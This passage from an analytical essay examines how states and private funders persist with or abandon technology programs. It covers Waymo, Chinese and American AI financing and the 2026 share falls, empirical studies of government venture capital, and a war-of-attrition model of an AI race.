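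Alphabet is a large creditor in Dewatripont and Maskin's sense, and Waymo's budget constraint was probably fairly soft. Its managers had reason to expect more money despite the losses, though not an unlimited amount. Alphabet continued to accept the losses but restrained spending. Waymo cut about 8% of its staff in early 2023 and stopped developing self-driving trucks that summer to concentrate on taxis.

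A private funder with enough cash can support a program for longer than a government does. Alphabet and Google have supported self-driving cars for 17 years, compared with 11 years for MITI's Fifth Generation project. DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle less than four years after hiring a company to build it.

### How much credit patience deserves

Waymo succeeded after years of investment, but other long-running programs failed. GM supported Cruise's taxis for eight years. Apple, which was as rich as Alphabet, worked on a car for about ten years and reportedly spent more than $10 billion before canceling it in February 2024 without selling one. Anyone who looks only at the driverless taxis now on the road will miss these programs, overestimate the benefit of waiting, and may conclude too readily that Waymo's competitors quit too early.

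Alphabet may also have waited because Waymo was doing well. Waymo was ahead of its competitors in 2020, so another billion dollars was more likely to produce a working service there than at Argo. Some of the difference that people attribute to patience was probably due to the quality of the projects.

The returns look less impressive for the industry as a whole. If Farley's 2022 figure of more than $100 billion was roughly right, Waymo's $126 billion valuation would barely cover what companies had spent by then, before counting later investment or the interest the money could have earned. Other surviving programs also have value, but investors have not yet received most of the combined value in cash.

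Uber also lost less by leaving early than it might seem. In 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, which gave it access to technology that Alphabet had paid to develop. Farley had reasoned similarly when he said that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. But Waymo may charge both companies heavily for access, or keep the best business for its own app.

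## Chinese and American AI funding in the 2026 market falls

Alphabet could wait for Waymo to become profitable because its own profits were much larger than Waymo's losses. By 2026, Alphabet and its biggest competitors were spending nearly all the cash from their older businesses on AI. The largest Chinese internet companies were in a similar position. AI shares then fell heavily in China from July and more mildly in the United States in October.

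### Who pays for AI in China

*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) describes China as financing AI through state-led funds, state-run banks and local government investment vehicles. This description fits chips well, but is less accurate for data centers and laboratories.

The best figures come from *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. The paper covers 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three big telecom operators and two AI laboratories. Rhodium expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and grow another 39% in 2027.

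China's big internet companies pay for their AI spending mainly with their own earnings and bank loans. In September ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China, according to 虎嗅's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a summary of Rhodium's findings. Chinese companies have mostly avoided the bond market. Banks require less disclosure than bond investors and readily accept data centers as collateral.

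AI laboratories have small revenues and few buildings or machines to pledge as collateral, so they raise money by selling shares. Four of the best known (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan from private investors and the stock market.

The state's share of funding varies across the industry. Government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Direct government investment accounts for about 30% in AI cloud computing. Private investors supply most of the money for models and applications.

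State funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in the Chinese AI industry as a whole in 2026, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Chinese AI companies had raised 282 billion yuan of equity by 21 August. If the 25% applies to that sum, they invested about 70 billion yuan, less than a tenth of what Rhodium's 13 companies expected to spend on infrastructure.

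Most Chinese AI money therefore comes from company earnings, banks and share sales, but the state has more influence than this suggests. It controls the telecom operators and the largest banks. Some private investment also originates as public money. Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that new capital for Chinese venture funds comes mainly from state-backed investors.

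DeepSeek is an example of a private laboratory quickly acquiring a state backer. A Chinese hedge fund paid for it until 2026. In June, China's national AI investment fund was reportedly close to joining its first outside funding round, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and attributes its valuation in part to an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. In Kornai's theory, such an expectation makes a budget constraint soft. DeepSeek's funding is still limited, however. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes its founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

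### Revenue and spending in both countries

The table compares the two countries using Rhodium's figures. Annual recurring revenue is roughly a company's latest monthly sales times twelve. The percentages in the third row are calculated from the two rows above.

| | China | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue of leading model developers | $10.7 billion | $105 billion |
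| Revenue as a share of spending | 7.7% | about 13% |
| Free cash flow of big internet and cloud companies, 2025 | 170 billion yuan | $191 billion |
| The same, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan | $14 billion |

The revenue row covers seven companies in China but only OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. It also leaves out indirect revenue from AI, such as the extra advertising Tencent sells because AI has made its ads more effective. Even so, American developers earn about ten times as much as Chinese ones, while American companies spend about six times as much on infrastructure. Neither country's developers earn enough from AI models to cover the industry's spending.

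AI revenue is growing fast in both countries. Zhipu's recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. But Chinese customers are used to free services and low prices, and price wars in online shopping have cut into the profits Alibaba uses to pay for AI.

American companies made up for their shrinking cash flow by borrowing. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised a net $90 billion from debt in 2025 and $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds. Lenders have become a little more cautious. In February investors offered almost $5 for every dollar of bonds the big companies sold, but by July they offered less than $2. That month Amazon had to pay about 0.2 percentage points more interest to sell the longest-dated part of a $25 billion issue. Dewatripont and Maskin would expect outside lenders to apply this kind of pressure,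 but it was still very mild.

### The fall in Chinese technology shares

The STAR 50 is an index of 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology exchange, many of them chipmakers. It fell around 17% in one week in mid-July as investors rapidly sold shares they had bought with borrowed money.

Beijing responded within days. On 20 July, a record 13.8 billion yuan flowed into the largest exchange-traded fund that follows the index. Such a fund holds the shares in an index and sells its own shares on a stock exchange. Traders thought most of the money came from the "national team", state-backed investors that buy shares to steady the market, but nobody confirmed this. At least five large insurers also promised to invest more. The index rose 11% the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026).

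The recovery did not last. By 27 October the STAR 50 had fallen 40% in less than four months, and about $480 billion of market value was gone. AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters article, found no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers. Two makers of optical parts for data centers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fell roughly 60% from their highs as Washington moved toward such a ban. Morgan Stanley's analysts also cited the weak Chinese economy and pressure on online retailers.

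High prices seem to be the most important of these causes. The STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' annual earnings at its peak and still at about 100 times after the fall, compared with about 30 times for the American Nasdaq 100. The STAR 50's price-to-earnings ratio fell by about 60% while its price fell by only 40%, so the companies' earnings must have risen considerably, unless changes in the index's membership explain the difference. Investors were mostly lowering what they would pay for companies that were still growing.

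State investors had helped to hold down the earlier rally by selling into it. Cailian Press's *稳市的国家队都买了啥？* (2026) covers 21 ETFs in which large state investors had big holdings. Investors put a net 671 billion yuan into these funds in October and November but withdrew a net 794 billion over the year, so there must have been a net outflow of nearly 1.5 trillion before October. Other investors also trade these funds, so not all of this was state selling. An investor who sells in a rally and buys after a 40% fall may do well, so the state investors' purchases are not good evidence that they are indifferent to profit.

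### What the State Council promised in November

The government's response grew during November as prices continued to fall. 中华网's *稳市的国家队都买了啥 重点增持ETF稳固市场* (2026) lists the main steps:

- On 2 November regulators cut the interest rate on central bank funding for company share buybacks from 1.25% to 1% and made the program permanent.
- On 22 November the stock exchanges let investors borrow more. Someone who put up 1 million yuan could now buy shares worth 1.25 million with borrowed money, up from 1 million.
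- On 27 November the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a bigger role for the national team.

According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the State Council also wanted to improve the "quasi-'stabilization fund' function" of Central Huijin, the national team's most important member. Huijin is the domestic arm of China's sovereign wealth fund and holds ETFs worth about 1.05 trillion yuan. The same day, the central bank promised to lend to Huijin if necessary. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, this made Huijin an extremely large funder.

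The STAR 50 rose 15% that day. A week earlier it had been down 43% from late July, so even after the gain it was probably still about a third below its July level. Reuters' *What is China's 'national team'* (2026) pointed out that the State Council gave no details of what would change.

State investors bought about $64 billion of ETFs in November, the most since Bloomberg Intelligence began keeping records in 2024, according to 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 中 '국가대표팀' 11월 ETF 역대 최대 640억달러 매수*. On 20 November, a record 90 billion yuan went into the funds that the national team favors.

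By this time, however, the national team no longer seemed to focus mainly on technology. In October and November the money went into funds that follow the whole market, first those holding the largest companies and later those holding medium-sized and small ones. Investors withdrew 11 billion yuan from industry and theme funds in November, after putting in 164 billion in July. AI companies still benefited, because they make up about 42% of the market by value. But the government was apparently trying to protect savers and the wider economy more than AI.

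Outsiders will find it harder to track the next round of state purchases. On 30 November, data providers and brokers lost access to the Shenzhen exchange's live figures on ETF inflows and outflows, which traders had used to spot state buying. The exchange will now publish the figures a day later, according to 信報's *中國據報暫停發布部分ETF實時交易數據*.

### Did any of this money reach the laboratories?

When Huijin buys an ETF, the fund buys existing shares from other investors, so the cash goes to them rather than to the companies. A company benefits only if it later sells new shares at a higher price.

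Suppose a laboratory plans to sell 10 million new shares at 100 yuan each, which would raise 1 billion yuan. If the price falls to 60 yuan, it would raise only 600 million. If state purchases then lift the price by 15%, to 69 yuan, it would raise 690 million. The state may have spent far more than the extra 90 million on those purchases, and the laboratory gets nothing unless it sells the shares.

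Most of the leading laboratories benefited even less directly. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, so the mainland funds that the national team bought do not hold their shares. Moonshot and DeepSeek had not listed. State purchases could help them only by improving general investor sentiment or making investors more confident that they could sell their stakes later.

The 21 funds took in 671 billion yuan in two months, more than nine times the estimated 70 billion that state funds had invested directly in AI companies by late August. This suggests that the 21 funds were a higher priority for the government than direct investment in AI. The state could afford to give AI much more, because even in 2027 the industry will account for only 1.5–2% of all investment in China. Rhodium expects any larger state effort to concentrate on chips, as the Big Fund already does, rather than on frontier laboratories.

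The fall was also likely to make it harder for technology companies to raise money. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, said in October that it would "put a stop" to many planned listings. Among recent listings, the robot maker Unitree had lost half its value since its debut in August, and the memory maker CXMT had lost more than a quarter in a month. Most of the laboratories' 179 billion yuan came in before the worst of the fall, so their fundraising in 2026 shows how much they depended on a rising market but doesn't show whether they can manage without one. Zhipu and Moonshot were worth nearly 50 times their recurring revenue when Rhodium wrote, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, so their valuations had further to fall.

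Larger Chinese companies were less exposed because they could also borrow. State banks have started offering loans based on a company's computing power and use of AI models, but a typical credit line is only several million yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). That would hardly matter to a frontier laboratory. In August Alibaba planned to raise HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling shares, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cloud Firms’ AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). Government officials had also reportedly discussed spending around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, mostly from government bonds and state funds. The plan was at an early stage, but if it goes ahead, the state will pay for a much larger share of Chinese AI than it does now.

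### The American companies' $828 billion

Five American companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 170 |
| Meta | up to 145 |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | up to 88 |

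Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The exception was Microsoft, whose operations had generated almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year, slightly more than its planned spending.

Investors reacted badly, and on 30 October the Nasdaq fell 2.9%. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. A poor forecast from Intel contributed to the fall. But American losses were small compared with Chinese ones. Three days earlier, the Nasdaq had been only about 6% below its record, while the STAR 50 had lost 40%.

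The spending plans date from October, so they show what the companies intended when the fall began, not how they responded to it. None of the five had clearly cut its plans by early December. Several AI developers had paused or delayed some work, but they cited safety and security, not a shortage of money. The five companies' next quarterly results, due from late January, will be a better test because managers will have had time to change their 2027 budgets.

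Data center leases make it difficult for companies to cut spending quickly. Six large American companies had about $1.2 trillion of these leases in August, including more than $820 billion for leases that had not yet started. A tenant that signs a ten-year lease must pay the rent even if it no longer needs the building. Part of the spending in 2027 and 2028 is therefore already fixed, and continued construction in those years will not necessarily mean the companies are still confident.

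### Suppliers that guarantee their customers' payments

Chip companies have made it easier to keep building by taking on some of their customers' risk. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, OpenAI will fill it with Nvidia's chips.

Suppose a developer borrows money to build a data center, and its tenant agrees to pay $1.5 billion a year for ten years. After four years the tenant runs out of money. A replacement will pay only $1 billion a year, which leaves a shortfall of $3 billion over the remaining six years. If the chip supplier has guaranteed the payments, it covers this loss, which would otherwise fall on the developer and its lenders. Because the lenders know about the guarantee from the start, they charge less interest and have less reason to ask whether the tenant's business makes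 sense.

The chip supplier gets a large order now in exchange for a possible loss later. That loss is most likely when demand for AI computing is weak, because that is when tenants fail and replacement tenants pay least. The supplier would then have to cover its customers' rent just as its own chip sales were falling.

Cytera also describes a deal that lets Google acquire up to $12.2 billion of shares in Marvell, a chip designer, mostly as Google buys Marvell's products. The deal works more like a discount than a guarantee, but it ties Marvell's finances to Google's future spending.

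Guarantees weaken the discipline that Dewatripont and Maskin expected from scattered lenders. In China, banks hoped that the government would rescue projects in which it held a stake. In the Ohio deal, Nvidia has put a similar promise in writing. Its promise has a limit, however, and its shareholders can estimate what it might cost them. The cost of a state rescue that is expected but never stated is much harder to estimate.

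### Who can overrule the investors

Founders' voting control protects some of these companies from shareholder pressure. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, as Page and Brin do at Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft, which account for $390 billion (47%) of the planned spending, have no founder with such control. If shareholder pressure were enough to force cuts, these two companies should make them first. Neither had clearly done so by early December, which suggests that their boards still supported the spending.

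Anthropic, which filed to list its shares on 26 October, proposed to give public investors even less say. Fortune reported that month that a trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, will elect most of the board. A single share, held by a company the seven founders own, will carry 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. The founders will lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

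Outside shareholders therefore could not vote to make Anthropic spend less, or to make it spend more if the directors decided to slow down. But Anthropic's structure does not protect it if new investors decide not to buy shares. Alphabet can ignore an unhappy shareholder because it can pay for computers with the profits from its search business, while a laboratory that needs new capital every year or two must persuade someone to supply it, whoever elects the board.

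The American government may also become a shareholder in AI companies. In June the Trump administration was reportedly discussing taking stakes in OpenAI and other major laboratories before they went public. Such stakes would make American AI finance a little more like China's.

### Why the more state-guided market fell further

Chinese AI shares fell much more than American ones, the opposite of what would be expected if state backing made AI funding steadier. Part of the gap comes from comparing a narrow, chip-heavy Chinese index with the much broader Nasdaq, but China's index of large companies had also dropped about 20% from its June high. Chinese shares had started from higher prices, small investors dominated the Chinese market, and American restrictions threatened some of the most popular companies.

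Official support probably made the rise and the fall steeper. One small investor told Reuters that he bought into the rally because he felt the government was behind companies like Unitree, whose shareholders included state-backed funds. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that concentrated state-backed capital contributed to bubble-like conditions because it arrived faster than the industry could use it. The state tried to restrain the rally by selling shares and limiting borrowing, while also encouraging savers to buy shares and help fund AI. Its November decision to let investors borrow more could cause the same problem again.

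Share prices are a poor guide to how much either country is building. Rhodium expects Chinese infrastructure spending to rise in 2027, and Alphabet expects to increase its own spending that year. Rhodium made its forecast in September, before the steepest part of the fall in Chinese share prices, so the forecast may be too high.

Some Chinese projects have already failed. More than half of the new computing centers in the first half of 2026 used finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the chips and the operator pays for them over time. A company in Sichuan that had bought chips this way went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies took direct losses in the second quarter. These lenders had to bear their losses, despite China's reputation for soft budget constraints, in which the state rescues firms that lose money. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*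 (2026) reports that in November an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centers without enough demand, which suggests that at least some people in the Party were worried about returns.

Limited access to chips also complicates the comparison. Tencent and Alibaba warned in November that new American restrictions would slow their growth in AI, and Tencent had already spent less than it wanted in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. If Chinese spending falls short in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to investors and how much to American export controls.

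## What the cases share, and what larger samples show

The outcome of the 2026 AI spending is not yet known, but most of the earlier programs have ended. The table lists answers to the same four questions for each one.

| Program | Promise; disappointment | Who could stop it | What they did | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason; technical | MITI, Ministry of Finance | Let it expire after an extra year | Researchers, free software |
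| Strategic Computing (US) | Machines that see and reason; technical | DARPA, Congress | Redirected it | Navlab, trained researchers |
| Expert-systems companies (US) | A mass market for AI; both | Investors, parent companies | Refinanced some, closed or sold others | Skills, some software |
| British AI after Lighthill | Intelligent programs and robots; technical | Science Research Council | Withdrew support | A small Edinburgh department |
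| Alvey (Britain) | A stronger computing industry; unclear | The government | Let it expire | Larger university departments |
| Unified System (USSR) | Copies of IBM's computers; technical | Soviet leadership | Kept refinancing it | Useful but dated computers |
| START (USSR) | New kinds of computer; little industrial use | Soviet government | Let it expire | A computing institute |
| Big Fund (China) | Chip self-sufficiency; technical | Central government | Expanded it twice | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT |
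| HSMC (China) | An advanced chip plant; both | District and central governments | Closed it | No working plant |
| Tsinghua Unigroup (China) | A national chip group; financial | Creditors, a court | Replaced the owners | YMTC and other businesses |
| SEMATECH (US) | Shared manufacturing methods; members held back | Congress, member companies | Redirected it, then gave up the subsidy | The consortium |
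| Elpida (Japan) | A national memory maker; financial | METI, banks | Refinanced it once, then refused | The Hiroshima factory |
| Rapidus (Japan) | 2-nanometer chips; technical so far | Japanese government | Increased support | Still running |
| Intel (US) | Advanced American chips; financial | US government | Exchanged grants for shares | Still running |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Driverless cars; both | Uber | Paid Aurora to take it | A stake in Aurora |
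| Argo AI | Driverless cars; both | Ford, Volkswagen | Closed it | About 550 engineers at Ford |
| Cruise | Driverless taxis; both | GM | Refinanced it, then closed the taxi service | Engineers on Super Cruise |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis; now mainly financial | Alphabet | Kept refinancing it | Taxis in 15 cities |
| Chinese AI, 2026 | Profitable AI; financial | Companies, banks, state funds | Kept building; the state bought shares | Undecided |
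| American AI, 2026 | Profitable AI; financial | Boards, lenders | No clear cuts by early December | Undecided |

### Which features go with persistence

Governments have persisted most where they had a security purpose, as with the Big Fund, Rapidus and Intel. But DARPA cancelled its land vehicle, which the army did not want, and Beijing let HSMC fail. Governments with a security purpose seem to keep pursuing the capability they want, but to support a particular project only while officials still believe it might deliver that capability.

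A foreign rival better explains why programs start than why they continue. Fear of Japan helped launch Strategic Computing, Alvey and SEMATECH, but in each case the government later stopped funding the program or changed its goal. A rival that can cut off supplies is different because it leaves the government with fewer alternatives.

The three fixed-term programs in the table (the Fifth Generation, Alvey and START) all ended roughly on schedule. A fixed term probably protects a program until the term ends, then makes the program easy to stop.

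A single funder can renew its support without anyone else's approval, but it can also end a whole field by withdrawing that support, as Britain's research council nearly did. Rich parent companies have the same freedom. Alphabet used it to keep Waymo going, while GM and Apple ended self-driving car projects they could have kept funding.

Officials have held on to weak Chinese chip plants when giving them up would have meant admitting a loss. Newcomers at DARPA, by contrast, closed projects their predecessors had started, and Ford's chief executive did the same with Argo.

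Twenty cases are too few to separate the effects of six features that so often occur together. Rapidus, for example, has a security purpose, one dominant funder and officials with little to gain from admitting failure. Larger samples can isolate some of these features, though each sample covers only part of the question.

### Private money in a downturn

The best evidence on markets concerns venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in exchange for shares. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched records of American venture deals with 2.68 million patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30%, while the number of late-stage deals did not measurably change.

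The fall in early-stage deals was entirely in deals with companies new to the investor. Follow-on deals, in which the lead investor had backed the company before, rose by 3.4 percentage points as a share of all deals, or about 15% of their usual share. Private investors therefore persist in bad times, mainly with companies they have already backed. One reason is that they expect trouble raising more money, so they save what they have for those companies.

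The new companies that venture investors chose in recessions were less inventive. In normal times, a patent from an early-stage venture-backed company was about three times as likely as other patents to be among the 1% most cited. In recessions it was about twice as likely. Companies that filed patents in both good and bad times did not become less inventive, so the drop came from a change in which companies were getting money and filing patents.

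Recessions do not appear to have made new ideas less promising, since neither biotechnology's nor consumer goods' share of deals changed. If new ideas had become less promising, biotechnology, whose products take years to reach customers, should have lost less investment than consumer goods. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), a revised version of the same study, traces the swings in highly innovative patenting to early-stage investment in startup hubs. In downturns, investors there tend to move toward less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit.

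Booms have the opposite effect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. A startup first funded in a busy quarter for new funding (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for one first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th). But if it went public, it was worth about $54 million more on its first day of trading. Companies from busy quarters also had more patents and more citations to those patents.

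More money seems to have caused some of this risk-taking. Pension funds and university endowments often treat venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established companies, as one category. When they put more into buyouts, startups tend to get more money too, even if their ideas are no better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used earlier buyout fundraising to isolate these increases, and found that the extra money still went to riskier startups.

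The many failures after the expert-systems boom are therefore weak evidence that its investors were foolish. The boom may still have been a bad bet overall. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could not calculate total returns, and they suspected that only experienced investors made money from riskier startups.

These results fit LMI, whose investors refinanced it while it was losing money. They are a poor guide to Waymo or the data centers of 2026, because those depend largely on a parent company's earnings. They also measure reactions to recessions, which can cut off funding for a technology that works well.

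### Government money under the same pressure

The trade war of 2018 and 2019 allowed a direct comparison of government and private investors. The United States put tariffs on many Chinese exports, which hurt some manufacturing industries much more than others. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, studied 5,518 Chinese venture funds and counted a fund as governmental if the state held at least 20% of it.

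| | Private funds | Government funds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average investment rate | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Fall in the most exposed industries (percentage points) | 2.3–2.4 | 0.7 |
| Fall as a share of the average | about 90% | about 19% |

The tariffs reduced both groups' chances of selling their stakes through a stock market listing by the same amount, so better prospects do not explain why the government funds stayed. This is the strongest statistical support for the belief that governments keep investing when private investors pull back. The published version, *Industrial policy in a new era* (2026), reaches the same main conclusion.

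The government funds joined fewer first rounds in the exposed industries but kept up their follow-on investments, much as American venture capitalists do in recessions. They also became more likely to support exposed companies that had recently applied for more patents.

Tariffs differ from other causes of disappointing returns, however, because they made a Chinese manufacturer less profitable but gave Beijing a stronger reason to support it. If the manufacturer's technology had failed instead, the government funds might have withdrawn too, as the authorities did from HSMC.

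### Do governments hold on to weak companies?

Two large studies of China appear to reach opposite conclusions. The less favorable one, *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022), examined direct subsidies to nonfinancial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. Listed companies in China received $4 billion in direct subsidies in 2007 and $29 billion in 2018. The study estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it sold for a given amount of labor, capital and materials.

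In China, less productive companies tended to get more subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies labeled as support for research or new equipment were not positively linked to later productivity. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy. SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary from a Stanford research center, adds that employment later declined, possibly because companies had adjusted their numbers to qualify.

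This looks like a soft budget constraint for large employers. But Branstetter and his coauthors call their analysis largely descriptive. If a government gives money to companies already in trouble, the money will seem to cause slow growth even if it helps a little. Their data also leave out cheap loans, tax breaks and government share purchases.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines such share purchases. It traces 1,863 Chinese government funds, with $912 billion in capital, through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that finally received the money, including 9,623 AI companies. At the time of investment, companies with private backers had produced about three times as much software as those with government backers. Afterward, the government-backed companies' output grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023.

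Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. If a government-backed company goes from 2 programs to 12 and a privately backed one goes from 6 to 30, the first has grown by 500% and the second by 400%, but the second has added more than twice as many programs. In the actual data, the privately backed companies also ended with more software in total. A count of programs also doesn't show whether anyone paid for them.

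Private investors still seem to have taken the government's choices seriously. The government invested first in about 71% of the AI companies that received both state and private money. Private money was more likely to follow when officials had picked the company directly than when they had invested through another fund. Large state payments to Rapidus have so far attracted much less private capital, though a chip factory is a far bigger risk than a software company.

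The two studies are compatible, because cash grants to large listed companies and shares in young ones serve different purposes. Local governments have also moved from grants to shares. In 2014 China changed its budget law to limit local borrowing and subsidies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) examines 415,662 venture investments, 107,109 of them by government funds. It finds that after the change, government venture investment rose by a further 0.4% for each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate. The effect is small, but it shows local governments redirecting their support when their budgets tighten. DARPA and MITI also redirected theirs, but for other reasons.

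The more affected cities then had fewer new companies but more patents. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, which uses 20 years of data from 280 Chinese cities, also found that government venture capital appeared to discourage new companies overall. Persistent state support can therefore help the chosen companies while making it harder for others to start.

Some evidence also suggests that new officials find it easier to change course. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used AI language models to extract policies from 3 million government documents issued between 2000 and 2022. According to VoxChina's summary of the study, policies persisted to some extent, but new local leaders often changed the favored industries to match those in their previous post. Such a change leaves a losing project with fewer defenders, though it doesn't amount to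 admitting that the old choices failed.

Beijing seems to believe that fear of blame affects investment. According to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, guidelines it issued in January 2025 called for reviewing the performance of government funds over longer periods and tolerating more failure. Officials might then be more honest about closing bad projects, or they might keep them going longer before anyone asks about them.

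### Why American programs outlive their prospects

Chinese data cannot show how an elected legislature behaves. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six American programs to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River nuclear reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells.

Cohen and Noll attribute persistence to politics. A small research project employs few people, so a legislator loses little by canceling it. Once the government starts building a large plant, contractors and workers depend on the money, and their representatives have a reason to defend the project even if its prospects have worsened.

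Suppose finishing a plant would cost $1 billion and bring the country only $400 million in benefits. The loss comes to about $2 per American, which hardly anyone will notice, but people in the plant's district will notice if the construction jobs disappear. Congress kept paying for the Clinch River reactor for years after the economic case for it had weakened, and ended the project only in 1983.

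The same politics could also end good programs. Cohen and Noll considered the satellite program the one clear success, yet the government stopped it, and the Reagan administration cut the solar program heavily while it was making progress. Their evidence suggests that the decision to continue or end a program often has little to do with results, so it does not support a general rule that states persist.

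This adds a factor missing from the six features, the number of people who depend on the spending. British AI and the Soviet computer program differed greatly in this respect. DARPA's land vehicle was small enough to cancel without much of a fight. By this reasoning, a government can more easily abandon an AI research project than a chip factory or a large data center.

### Missing cases and mixed money

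Cohen and Noll's sample was small, and its six programs were big and controversial, like most of those in the table. Writers choose dramatic cases, which can distort the apparent rate of persistence. Suppose governments stop 70 of every 100 disappointing programs. If historians write about all 30 that continue but only 10 of those that stop, 75% of the recorded cases will show persistence, although the true rate is 30%. The bias can also run the other way, since a sudden collapse makes a better story than a slow decline.

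Private failures are probably even harder to find. A government program leaves budgets, hearings and official evaluations, but a company can drop a project it never announced. The venture capital databases help because they include failures, but only of companies that found an investor.

Mixed ownership makes it hard to tell whether the state or private investors persisted. A fund that Chen and colleagues counted as governmental could have been 80% private, with a private firm choosing the investments. Managers who accept state money may also differ from those who refuse it. According to SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, the average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government-linked capital, and the best-performing private firms disliked it most. A state-backed fund may therefore do badly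 because better managers turned down state money.

Even recorded closures can be hard to interpret. ChinaTalk reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, while the state was committing more money to the industry. Many may never have had a product, since Beraja and colleagues found about 1.4 million Chinese companies whose registered descriptions mention AI or related work. Government funds had invested in fewer than 1% of these 1.4 million companies by 2023. The closures could therefore be mostly private failures, or could include many state-backed companies that officials quietly stopped supporting.

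## What unequal sensitivity to profit does to an AI race

Governments sometimes keep paying after private investors would stop, though less reliably than many people believe. That difference could still decide a race between a government and a company. The simplest model of such a race is the war of attrition, in which two sides pay to stay in a contest until one gives up.

### A war of attrition

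Suppose a company that must earn a profit competes with a state that does not need to. Each pays 1 a year to stay in the contest, and the last one left wins a prize worth 10. If the company is certain that the state will never quit, it would be paying 1 a year with no chance of winning. It therefore quits at once, and the state wins after paying almost nothing.

Even a small chance that the state will quit can be enough to keep the company in the race. Suppose staying for a year costs 1, the prize is worth 10, and the state has a chance q of quitting that year. The expected gain from staying is 10q, so the company should stay whenever q is above 10%. If the prize were worth 100, the threshold would be 1%. Investors who think AI will be enormously valuable can therefore have good reason to keep funding the company against a rival that is very unlikely to quit.

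The company would become more pessimistic about the state quitting the longer the state stayed in the race. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is an even chance that the state will never quit, and that otherwise the state has a 30% chance of quitting each year. The overall chance that the state quits in the first year is then 15%, which is high enough for the company to keep paying. If the state is still in the race a year later, the company's estimate drops to 12.4%. After another year it drops to 9.9%, and the company leaves. A state that secretly wanted to quit could therefore win by holding out for two years.

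This kind of staying power helps only if the rival believes in it. When neither side has a reputation for stubbornness, the standard solution is for each to quit at random, at a rate that makes staying and leaving equally attractive to the other. If the prize is worth 10 and each side spends 1 a year, that rate is 10% a year. On average, the contest then lasts five years and the two sides together spend 10, the full value of the prize.

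### A rival with deep pockets

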